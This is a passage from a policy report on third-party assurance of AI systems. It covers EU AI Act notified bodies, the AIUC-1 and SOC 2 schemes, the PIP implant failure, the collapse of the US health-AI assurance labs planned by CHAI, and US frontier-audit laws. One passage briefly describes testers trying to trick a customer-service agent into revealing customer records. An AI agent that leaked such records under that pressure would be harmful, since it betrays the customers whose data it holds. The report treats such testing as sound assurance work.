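| Biometrics, such as remote identification and emotion recognition | The provider, if it fully applies the official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires, which is often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

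Self-assessment therefore covers many of the uses that most affect people's lives. Hiring software like that of Pymetrics falls into this group, although it took outside researchers with data on real applicants to find the jobs where Black candidates fared badly. Under self-assessment, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documents against the law, signs a declaration, and adds the CE mark. A system that a notified body has assessed carries the same mark, followed by that body's identification number. Few buyers are likely to know that a mark without this number rests on the provider's own assessment.

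The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to these other uses without new legislation. It has to consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

For biometrics, the choice depends on harmonised standards, European standards that give providers who follow them a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research note updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management, appeared that month, and the others were still in development. If the rest don't arrive by December 2027 and the Commission doesn't issue substitute specifications, all providers of biometric systems will need a notified body.

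A sepsis alert that guides treatment would generally count as a medical device in the EU and need assessment by a notified body under device law. That body would check the AI Act's requirements as part of the same assessment. Other products may not need third-party assessment. According to the recitals of the European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adding a high-risk AI component to a product does not automatically make such assessment mandatory. If the law on that product lets a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead, it can still do so, provided that it also applies standards covering all the AI requirements.

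None of this applies to a frontier developer's general-purpose model on its own. The developer has separate duties under the Act, but no notified body certifies that its model adds no serious biological risk.

### What a notified body may do

Annex VII of the AI Act gives notified bodies more access than most outside evaluators get. They can examine the training and test data, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy them, they must run their own. They can also ask for the trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed. These powers also cover AI in products such as medical devices, and the amendment extended the annex's rules on quality management and periodic audits to that AI. A certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw it if the system no longer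 complies.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the system continues to learn after certification and the provider described the changes in advance in the documents it submitted. This exception could matter a good deal for a sepsis alert that each hospital retrains on its own patients' data, because hundreds of hospitals might otherwise each need a separate assessment. Under the exception, the notified body approves the retraining procedure and may never see the model that a particular hospital uses.

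The Act forbids notified bodies to give advice that would compromise their independence or to assess systems they helped to design. But the provider can normally choose any notified body and pays its bill, so the largest self-interest threat remains. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority assesses it instead.

The amendment creates a better arrangement for a small group of systems. The Commission's AI Office supervises high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or puts into a very large online platform. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays the body directly. The Commission can end the assignment at once if the body does poor work. This is close to the British "skilled person" review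 of financial firms. The arrangement would be sensible for all notified-body work, but it will mostly apply to biometric systems, because the amendment leaves many other cases to national authorities or self-assessment.

### The shortage of notified bodies

A member state must have a national authority in place before that authority can designate notified bodies. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the law, only 9 of the 27 member states had designated both the authority that polices the market and the one that approves notified bodies by 17 June 2026. In another 12 the position was partly clear, and 6 had named neither. Few notified bodies, if any, can have completed designation under the AI Act by then. TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* (2026) records that in July the German TÜV companies, which want this work, were still asking their government to build the process quickly.

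Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that an association of medical-device assessors had warned earlier that a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices could "massively hinder" the Act. Delays to the standards make the shortage worse, because providers who can't use a standard to assess themselves need a notified body.

The amendment tries to relieve this in two ways. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can use a single application for both laws, where the law on those products provides for one. They can also assess AI in those products before they are designated under the AI Act, if an authority has already checked their independence and competence, but they must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. According to the official explanation, this power lasts 18 months from July 2026. If that is taken literally, the power would run out about six months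 before the requirements for AI in products take effect, so authorities will have to process the applications promptly to avoid a gap.

Designation will also specify which kinds of AI a body may assess. The amendment lists separate codes for systems that process images, text, sound and structured data, and another for generative AI. A body that knows X-ray software well might therefore lack the right code for an AI note-taker. These limits should improve the quality of assessments, but they will spread the available experts more thinly.

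High-risk systems already on the market when the requirements take effect are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

Private schemes can move faster. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks for a user. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the insurer among AVERI's donors. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and harm to society. To be certified, a company must submit its agent to technical tests as well as show its policies.

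SOC 2 is older and more general. An accounting firm examines a company's controls over its systems against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The criteria always include security and may include availability, reliable processing, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. A Type 2 examination could detect that someone had switched off a filter for one group of users, if the filter was among the controls in scope. The firm issues a signed attestation, not a certification, though companies often advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified". A reader needs the full report to learn which controls the accountants tested and which failed.

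Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including new technical tests every quarter. The two complement each other well. If a company sells a customer-service agent, for example, the accountants could confirm that only authorised staff had access to customers' records from January to June, while the testers tried to trick the agent into revealing those records.

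Quarterly testing is the scheme's best feature, because yearly audits are too infrequent for an agent whose underlying model changes several times a year. At the rate the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow almost sixfold between yearly audits, but by a little more than half between quarterly ones.

AIUC-1 also has a commercial owner, whose incentives are mixed. An insurer that covers certified agents will lose money if the tests are too easy, which is a good reason to trust it more than a company that only sells certificates. But it also wants customers, and it would attract few if most applicants failed. Even a strict certificate for a customer-service agent would be no evidence about biological risk or the patients the sepsis alert missed.

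### Choosing between them

The main advantage of certification is that a buyer can compare two products without reading two long reports. The certifying body can also act later by suspending the certificate. However, standards take time to develop. The first European standard for high-risk AI took almost three and a half years from the Commission's request, and frontier models changed substantially in that time. Certification also tends to focus on requirements that people can agree on, which is why management systems got a certifiable standard long before anyone agreed how accurate a sepsis alert should be.

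Advisory reviewers can pursue the problems they find, whether or not a standard covers them. When METR found that Anthropic's survey counted an employee who had never directly answered the key question, it could follow up and explain why this mattered. A certifier working through a fixed list might have recorded only that the company had done a survey.

Companies can easily oversell advisory work. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then take as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, and so has an interest in stricter rules about who may do them, but the example is still realistic. The usual remedy is to state the scope in the report, which does little for customers who see only the press release. A contract could forbid the company to use the words "certified"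 or "approved", and require any public reference to the report to include the version tested and the main exclusions.

Price competition is a danger for both advisory assurance and formal certification. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an employee of the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Formal rules help only if someone enforces them and there are enough competent people to follow them. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a column republished by CPA Practice Advisor, argues that Illinois has this problem because its new law requires audits from a profession that doesn't yet exist.

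The choice between advisory assurance and formal certification depends mostly on whether people agree on the criteria and can check the answer. For the sepsis alert, certifying a specific version is a reasonable goal, because laboratories know how to count missed cases and false alarms. Certifying the biological claim would be premature, because experts still disagree about how well any test predicts real danger. But parts of that claim are much easier to certify. An accountant or certifier could check that the filters ran on every route to the model, that the weights were secure, and that nobody released a version without the approval the company's policy requires. Certifying those parts and having a specialist evaluator give an advisory opinion on the biology seems better than certifying the whole claim or none of it.

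### The PIP breast implants

The breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) are the standard example of a failure of formal approval. European law required a notified body to approve makers of breast implants, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company, to assess its quality system. PIP then filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved documents. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud in 2013.

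TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. The auditors never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. Comparing purchases of the approved gel with the number of implants sold might have exposed the fraud, because PIP was buying too little gel for its output.

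Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, and the German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what duties it had as the notified body. The court ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that the purpose of a notified body's work was to protect patients, but that national law determined when a patient could claim damages.

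The national courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, having found no sign that TÜV Rheinland had overlooked such evidence. In a health insurer's case in 2020, the same court ruled that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court. In 2018, France's highest civil court overturned a judgment that had favoured TÜV Rheinland, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that the company had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintained throughout that PIP had deceived it too.

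The case weakens the argument that certification is better because it is enforceable. A woman harmed in 2008 might wait more than ten years to learn whether she could claim from the certifier, and the answer could vary by country. But advisory work would not necessarily have protected her better. A consultant hired by PIP to write a private report would have depended just as much on what PIP chose to show, and probably wouldn't have owed patients anything. The failure was in what the auditors checked, since they had approved a system for making implants, which patients and surgeons reasonably understood as approval of the implants.

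The EU has since changed its medical device law to require notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product. These rules would apply to a sepsis alert that needs a notified body's approval. The AI Act requires periodic audits and allows extra tests during them, but its Annex VII has no equivalent rule on unannounced visits, so a maker of biometric software may always know when the auditors are coming.

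A vendor can swap an AI model remotely in a few minutes, with nothing to hide in a factory, so swapping a model is even easier than swapping the silicone in an implant. A notified body could record a digital fingerprint of the version it assessed and compare it with the software running at a few customers' sites, without warning the vendor. This check would cost very little. For systems that hospitals retrain, it would have to cover the retraining software and the vendor's original model, because the final versions are supposed to differ.

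## Who assures AI in health care

European law required an outside body to approve PIP's manufacturing before surgeons used its implants. But hospitals can install many AI tools that no regulator has examined, and the doctors and nurses who use them may not know which ones are unexamined.

### What regulators review before sale

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI that counts as a medical device, such as software that looks for signs of a stroke on a brain scan. By September 2026 it had authorised about 1,600 AI devices, more in radiology than in any other field (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Most went through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a new device is similar enough to one already on sale. This is quick, but if the evidence for the earlier device was thin, the new one can be authorised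 on thin evidence too.

FDA authorisation doesn't prove that a device improves patient outcomes. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) looked for trials of every AI device the agency had authorised by 5 December 2025. Lunde could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered prospective trial, and only three to an evaluation of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Three is very few, even though the search may have missed trials that described the software under another name, and a program that measures a heart chamber has little need for a trial with deaths as its outcome.

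Other software gets no review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes administrative software from the definition of a device. It also excludes some decision support, broadly where the software doesn't analyse images or signals and a clinician can check the basis for each recommendation. Vendors have mostly sold AI note-takers as documentation tools, without FDA review. The invented sepsis alert is a borderline case, but a nurse paged at night can't realistically check how it reached its score, which is a good argument for treating it as a device.

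A federal rule finalised in late 2023 relied on disclosure for some of these tools. According to Healthcare Dive, it required developers of decision-support and predictive tools in government-certified health software to share information such as intended uses and known risks. Disclosure helps buyers ask better questions, but the rule did not require outside testing.

The FDA had still not settled its approach to generative AI by late 2026. In August, the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should assess generative devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI was also among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Neither step changes what vendors have to do now.

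In the EU, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs a certificate from a notified body. Scheduling and billing tools fall outside device law there too. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees the market, but private "approved bodies" do most reviews before sale, and Britain also accepts many devices with the EU's CE mark. British device rules are based on older EU directives, which let the makers of much low-risk software declare their own compliance. A product sold only in Britain may therefore not need an outside check that would be required in Germany.

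Even a thorough review before sale can't show how a product will work on a particular ward. In Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024), Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, said that hospitals had to validate AI where they used it, and that he knew of no US health system capable of doing so. He was probably too harsh on the largest systems, given that Mass General Brigham later ran a silent trial of Epic's sepsis model, but he seems to have been right about most hospitals.

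### The plan for a national network

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) set out to fill this gap. It began in 2021 as a small group of volunteers and grew to about 3,000 member organisations, including hospitals, technology companies and patient groups. In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), which the medical journal JAMA first published online in December 2023, Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed a public-private partnership to support laboratories across the country. The laboratories would test models against agreed practices and share reports on how each performed over time and at different sites.

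Two of the nine authors were government officials. Troy Tazbaz directed digital health at the FDA, and Micky Tripathi was the national coordinator for health IT. Another author, Brian Anderson, was a physician who had helped found CHAI and soon became its first chief executive.

The paper was fairly cautious. It also considered local, commercial and government-run laboratories, and suggested starting with a small number that would try different approaches, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. Anderson was much bolder. In March 2024 he said CHAI expected about 30 laboratories to be running that year and would publish public report cards, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. He compared the idea to Consumer Reports, the American magazine that tests household products.

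The laboratories were to be based at member institutions such as Duke, Mayo Clinic and Stanford, according to Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit*. The choice made sense because these institutions have the patient data and the statisticians. But a vendor might reasonably hesitate to submit its model to a university hospital that builds its own AI.

### The rules for laboratories

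In October 2024 CHAI published a draft scheme for certifying the laboratories. It developed the scheme with the ANSI National Accreditation Board, a US accreditation body, starting from ISO 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. The requirements included disclosure of conflicts of interest between laboratories and developers (CHAI, 2024). Results could go on a "model card", a label listing a model's intended uses, performance and known risks.

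The rule Anderson described to reporters was stricter than a disclosure requirement, because a laboratory can disclose a conflict and still have it. He told Healthcare Dive that CHAI would verify that laboratories had no financial connection with developers, and he told Axios that laboratories should have no "commercial entanglements" with the vendor whose model they were checking.

The final version relied mainly on disclosure. The *CHAI Assurance Service Provider Certification Handbook* (Hill, 2025) requires each provider to attest that its data sources are free of conflicts "unless disclosed". An organisation that both supplies data and sells AI must put a firewall between the two. The policy bans payment tied to a particular result, withholding unfavourable data, and secret partnerships between developers and data suppliers.

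The penalties for violating the conflict policy were mild. A provider would get a written warning for a first violation, even a wilful one. A second would take it off CHAI's list for three months, and a third would remove it, though it could reapply in a year. A separate code of conduct did allow CHAI to revoke certification for offences such as selective reporting of results.

The handbook also left developers with much of the control. Performance reports had to meet "the defined parameters approved by the model developer", and publishing the results was optional. Providers that issued validation reports had to use CHAI's testing frameworks, however, which would have made it harder for developers to choose flattering measures. CHAI also planned regular compliance audits, but it would not receive confidential results unless the customer agreed in writing, and it is hard to see how it could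 have judged the quality of reports it had no right to read.

### Who pays

CHAI got some of its money from the organisations whose interests it had to balance. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* cites an agreement under which founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million. One start-up said that some young companies shared revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. The terms are not public. If CHAI also certified any of those companies, it would have earned money from their sales.

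At CHAI's meeting in Las Vegas in October 2024, about 80 people from member organisations were still asking who the laboratories' main customers would be, who would pay for validation, and how poorer hospitals would get to see the findings. At about the same time, Anderson told reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

These issues had to be settled early because hospitals would be tempted to wait for one another to pay, and developers would expect a say over the results if they paid. Government money would have avoided both problems, but CHAI had not been promised any.

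### Heart-failure tests at BeeKeeperAI

BeeKeeperAI, a secure-computing company, became the first certified provider in May 2025. It partnered with the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta, which curated records of patients with chronic heart failure for developers to test their models on. BeeKeeperAI would charge developers according to the data needed, the time taken and the complexity of the model. Michael Blum, its chief executive, said a simple validation might take a week.

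Morehouse's records cover patients from many racial, ethnic and economic groups, so the service could have shown weaknesses that a developer's own data concealed. But Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* also reported several limits:

- No model was under test at the launch, and none was waiting.
- The vendor could decide when and whether to publish its results.
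- The service could not test a model on the records of the hospital that wanted to buy it.
- Mount Sinai was an investor in BeeKeeperAI.

The investment is the least troubling of these. It gives Mount Sinai a reason to want repeat customers, a problem common to paid auditors, but no stake in any particular heart-failure model.

Letting developers choose whether to publish does more damage. Suppose ten developers test their models and four do badly. If those four don't publish, hospitals see six good reports and can't tell the failures from the many products that nobody has tested. CHAI could easily have fixed this by listing every test at its start, as registries do for clinical trials. But then fewer developers might have come forward, including those already selling their products, whose customers most need the test. Blum said that some developers were starting to do so and that another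 validation "could create waves for them".

Even a good result from external validation could not have replaced local testing, since Epic's sepsis model performed very differently from one hospital to the next. Anderson had promised in March 2024 to support both external and local validation, but the first service offered only external validation.

### From laboratories to partners

Anderson later told Fierce Healthcare that the laboratory idea had collapsed in early 2025, near the start of President Trump's second term. CHAI announced no change until June. On 3 June 2025, Anderson was still telling members that "the assurance labs are not dead" and described the new direction as a difference in "naming conventions".

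CHAI now used the term "assurance resource providers", and that month it added four companies to the list: Signal1, LensAI (now Complira), ALIGNMT AI and Ferrum. They help hospitals manage AI they have already installed. Signal1, for example, sells what it calls an AI management system. This can be a valuable product, but a hospital that uses it is supervising its own tools, and no third party has reached a conclusion about whether they work.

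CHAI's *Assurance Resource Providers*, a web page about the scheme, nevertheless gave a single list of six criteria for certification. Four of them cover how test data is handled and how a model's performance is reported, which suit BeeKeeperAI far better than a company that sells management software. CHAI had certified two laboratories by October 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*, though it had once expected to certify about 30 within a year.

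Signal1 signed its certification agreement in October 2025. On 11 February 2026 its representative told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI was rebranding the programme and had asked companies to immediately stop calling themselves certified. CHAI said it had moved to a "broader Partner Program" because members wanted a range of tools and frameworks.

In a statement CHAI (2026) published in March, Ferrum's chief executive said the programme involved aligning with CHAI's frameworks and documenting a company's capabilities. "Partner" describes this more accurately than "certified", because it doesn't suggest that anyone has tested a product. But a hospital that had chosen a supplier in December partly for its CHAI certificate could reasonably have asked what the certificate had meant.

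CHAI has since concentrated on guidance. It published detailed playbooks for hospitals in 2026, and in July it launched an initiative to help public health agencies evaluate and use generative AI, according to *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). By December, states were setting up sandboxes, supervised programmes for trying out health AI, while federal regulation stalled. The laboratories were supposed to supply proof that the tools work, and Anderson argues in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026) that the lack of such proof is the industry's biggest obstacle.

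### The dispute with the health department

Politicians had objected to CHAI long before the laboratories failed. At a congressional hearing in May 2024, the Republican representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks said that such groups showed signs of attempted regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules it is supposed to follow. Jeff Shuren, who then led the FDA's device centre, replied that the agency might consider anything useful CHAI produced, but "they don't work for us, we don't work for them". A month later, Republican lawmakers told the FDA that they supported its objectives but warned against outsourcing its role to an organisation that didn't guarantee small businesses a place in its governance.

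Shuren's answer was slightly oversimplified. Tazbaz and Tripathi had helped write the JAMA paper and also sat on CHAI's board as non-voting members. Both resigned in July 2024. Tripathi told Fierce Healthcare that he left after becoming the health department's chief AI officer, and the FDA said it no longer needed to be involved at that level. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* instead reported that the two men cited conflicts of interest.

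The Biden administration kept promoting the idea. In September 2024 Andrea Palm, the deputy health secretary, announced that the administration would launch a national network of laboratories, and Anderson said he didn't know what the announcement meant. In January 2025 the health department cited the JAMA paper in a strategy and said it might consider making rules to support public-private validation. An industry body could plausibly have gained semi-official power, but it never did.

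The Trump administration attacked CHAI publicly in October 2025. In *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, published in the Washington Examiner, deputy health secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA commissioner Marty Makary wrote that their predecessors had given CHAI and its "Big Tech backers" the power to regulate start-ups. They called this "regulatory outsourcing" and refused to make taxpayers fund laboratories that the government couldn't hold accountable. O'Neill also told Politico that CHAI could become a "cartel", and that companies shouldn't feel compelled to submit their work to "the analysis of their competitors".

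The claim that CHAI had power to regulate was wrong, and O'Neill more or less conceded this. *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes a follow-up interview in which he said he wanted to correct "the perception that this organization is a regulator". His worry about competitors is better founded. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were founding partners, which guaranteed them seats on a board that advised CHAI's directors. Julie Yoo of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had similarly argued that big corporations use safety as a pretext for seizing a market, though her firm invests in start-ups and had its own interest in lighter rules.

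Anderson replied that CHAI's work was voluntary and unrelated to government regulation, and that CHAI would adapt to whatever policy the government chose. He told Gizmodo that about 700 of the 3,000 members were start-ups and that each company got only one seat in a working group. He also said start-ups joined to learn what hospitals wanted to buy, not because they were under pressure.

Seats in working groups are a weaker protection than Anderson suggested, since the founding partners' advisory board dealt with governance. But O'Neill's evidence was second-hand. He said industry officials had told him start-ups felt they needed to join, which does not show that CHAI had kept a product off the market. CHAI had tested too few products to have kept many off the market. If the main concern was accountability, the government could have designated and supervised the laboratories itself, as EU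 countries do with notified bodies. The health department rejected the laboratories without proposing anyone else to do their work.

CHAI lost Microsoft and Amazon as members after the attack. Anderson said that no hospital or other care provider had left and that several had joined, including the University of Texas. He called O'Neill's article a surprise because CHAI had met with several of the department's agencies that year at the administration's request.

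### Did hospitals want laboratories?

Anderson gave a largely non-political explanation for the failure. He told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI had expected doctors and nurses to care most about testing before purchase, but had learned that they cared more about monitoring after installation. He said one of the country's best-funded hospitals, which he didn't name, had told him it was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models and could not afford to oversee many more.

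Signal1's chief operating officer, Mara Lederman, gave a similar account of hospitals that had bought AI quickly and found that procedures designed for a few pilots wouldn't work for 100 or 300 tools. Her company sells a remedy for this problem, but her account is plausible.

This explains why CHAI added monitoring but not why it dropped the laboratories. CHAI had originally planned for them to evaluate models before deployment, during implementation and afterwards, so the plan already included monitoring. Hospitals need both testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. Monitoring can reveal that an alert has begun to page nurses twice as often, but by then the hospital has bought it and patients have been exposed to any faults that an earlier test would have caught. CHAI may have dropped the laboratories because nobody was willing to pay for public results, which seems at least as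 good an explanation as a lack of interest.

People inside the organisation, speaking anonymously, were harsher. An executive who had worked closely with CHAI said it had assembled a large and motivated coalition but had "thus far failed to deliver". An executive with direct knowledge of its work, possibly the same person, said it had rushed to define products before its members agreed on a common goal, and had not clearly told them about its change of direction. This person doubted that CHAI would regain the trust of the members it had lost, but thought the dispute with the government had made it pay more attention to its remaining members. Anonymous complaints deserve some caution, but CHAI's public record supports the one about poor communication. It is unclear whether the 32 companies that Anderson said had shown interest in the laboratories were ever told that the plan had been dropped.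 He said many of them had become assurance resource providers, but three of those providers said their formal relationship with CHAI began only in 2025.

### The alternatives

Most of the schemes that have grown up since examine organisations, which is easier than testing models and needs no patient data.

| Scheme | What it examines | Advisory or formal | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
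| FDA or notified-body review | One product, for a stated use | Formal, and a legal condition of sale where it applies | Established, but some health software falls outside it |
| BeeKeeperAI's heart-failure tests | A model, on two institutions' records | Advisory: the developer gets a report | CHAI has told its providers to stop using the word "certified" |
| URAC accreditation | An organisation that makes or uses AI | Formal but voluntary | First three recipients in August 2026 |
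| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Nothing itself; it advises organisations that use AI | Advisory | Published in September 2025 |
| Joint Commission certification | An organisation that uses AI | Formal but voluntary | First health system in July 2026 |
| NIH pilot | Neither; it studied the difficulties researchers have | Advisory | Recommended a laboratory in March 2026 |
| A hospital's own testing | A model, as the hospital uses it | Internal, with no outside status | Feasible for large systems, hard for small ones |

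URAC is a non-profit that accredits health care companies. Its AI programme, which began in 2025, looks at how an organisation governs AI, manages the risks and monitors its tools. On 3 August, URAC (2026) announced the first three recipients, none of which is a hospital: SandsRx, a specialty pharmacy; Guidehealth, which helps health plans and hospitals connect patients with care programmes; and RediMinds, a consultancy that uses AI in its dispute-resolution business.

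RediMinds said the process had led it to train staff about "shadow AI" (tools employees use without approval) and to clarify what they may type into public chatbots. These are sensible improvements, and they give a good idea of the kind of fault such a review finds. The recipients' accounts are all positive, as would be expected in URAC's own press release.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has far greater reach. When Joint Commission (2025) announced its partnership with CHAI, it spoke of bringing AI guidance to more than 80 per cent of the country's health care organisations and programmes. Their guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, has seven elements, including clear responsibility for AI, protection of patients' data, checks for bias, and staff training. It advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether they will validate it on a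 sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. It also advises hospitals to monitor the tools they use, most often those that affect clinical decisions, and to report safety problems confidentially to an independent body that can spot patterns across hospitals.

That reporting proposal is the part most likely to help other hospitals. A faulty update might cause one missed case in each of 20 hospitals, and no hospital would see the pattern on its own. But reporting is voluntary, and the document states that it isn't intended to validate AI tools.

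In June 2026 the Joint Commission turned the guidance into a certification for organisations. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reported that the program does not certify individual products. CHAI no longer lets its partners call themselves certified, but the same article reported that CHAI's playbooks give hospitals a framework for earning the Joint Commission's certification.

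The requirements are deliberately loose. Ken Grubbs of the Joint Commission told Healthcare Dive that hospitals need a governance structure, some kind of register of their AI products, and a way to track changes to them, but can design the structure themselves. His colleague William Walders said they had considered prescribing who should sit on the governing group, but then thought of small clinics where the chief operating officer also does maintenance. The flexibility is reasonable, since a scheme that only rich hospitals could pass would be of little use. But one certified hospital may check its AI much more carefully than another, and patients can't tell the difference from the certificate.

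Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), New Jersey's largest health network, announced in July that it was the first to be certified. It said the certification showed that it had the safeguards and monitoring to support "safe, transparent, and effective use" of AI. A patient could easily mistake approval of the network's procedures for approval of the AI products it uses, as with PIP's implants.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, ran a pilot with MITRE, the research organisation where Anderson used to work. The pilot used real projects to study how biomedical researchers develop AI. NIH (2026) reported that researchers lacked standard guidance and often built their own tools at great expense. It recommended an AI Assurance Lab that would produce benchmarks, testing methods and playbooks. The lab might develop better tests for everyone, but the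 plan is for it to support researchers, not to approve products for hospitals.

The American Heart Association's project with the company Dandelion Health is the closest to CHAI's original idea. Fierce Healthcare reported in February 2026 that the two were working on a laboratory to validate AI that predicts cardiovascular and related conditions. The project is much smaller than a national network, which may be an advantage because specialists in one field can agree on suitable data and measures more easily than specialists across all of medicine.

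### Testing by hospitals themselves

Without a national network, the work falls mostly on hospitals. Sanford Health ran 48 medical centres and more than 200 clinics in the Midwest when Axios described it in 2024. Its governance committee vets each new AI product, and a data analytics team then validates it before anyone may use it. David Newman, one of its medical chiefs, had received 22 emails from AI companies in a single day. He said the process took a great deal of work, still relied on outside studies, and was hardly sustainable for smaller systems.

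A hospital's own test is the most relevant one for its patients, but it isn't third-party assurance. The hospital usually has no reason to publish the results, so a clinic in another state could still buy a faulty product that Sanford has rejected.

Small hospitals are in the worst position. In a December 2025 JAMA article summarised by OR Manager (2025), legal scholars welcomed the Joint Commission guidance but warned that hospitals with limited resources could struggle with the local validation and monitoring it recommends. Outside help may not solve this problem if it is expensive. The Paragon Health Institute, a health policy think tank, warns that the cost of third-party certification could divide well-financed health systems from rural ones.

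Until someone pays for shared tests, a small hospital's best protection is probably its contract. The contract could require the vendor to run the product silently on the hospital's own patients before the first payment, hand over the full results of any outside validation, and give notice of every update. One small hospital may not have much bargaining power, but 20 of them buying together would, and they could pool their records for the silent test.

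## What laws and agreements require

The new American laws on AI auditing mostly concern frontier developers. They don't require makers of hospital software to have an audit, so a small hospital has to bargain with its vendor for test results. By December 2026, only Illinois had passed a law requiring frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and the requirement takes effect in 2028. The other rules leave the audit to the company or are still proposals.

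| Rule and status | Who must have an audit | Against what | By whom | With what access | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | One section of the Act, and the developer's own safety framework | An outside auditor that the developer picks and pays | All materials "reasonably necessary", unredacted | The state and the public, after the developer's redactions |
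| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (enacted, but audits are voluntary) | Nobody | State law, by methods the auditor proposes | From 2029, a registered auditor, which may also be a state-designated IVO | Whatever the contract allows | The auditee |
| White House accord (voluntary) | The six companies that signed | The company's own controls | An "external auditor", undefined | The published deadlines set no terms | A committee of the company's board |
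| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | The code's rules for testing models | Qualified independent evaluators, if the company can find any | Enough to run the tests | The Commission's AI Office |
| Great American AI Act (proposed) | Large frontier developers, twice a year | The Act, and whether the framework is adequate | An IVO with a federal licence | Unredacted materials, staff and records | A federal agency, with combined summaries for the public |
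| Anthropic's framework (proposed) | Developers of advanced AI, regularly | The developer's own risk report | An evaluator with no financial interest in the developer | The unredacted report, the best models, answers to questions | The public |

### Illinois SB 315

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's AI safety bill on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers. The audit rule applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. Smaller companies with equally powerful models must publish basic information and report serious incidents, but do not need an audit. The Act does not cover specialised biology models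 trained with less computing power, even if they are dangerous.

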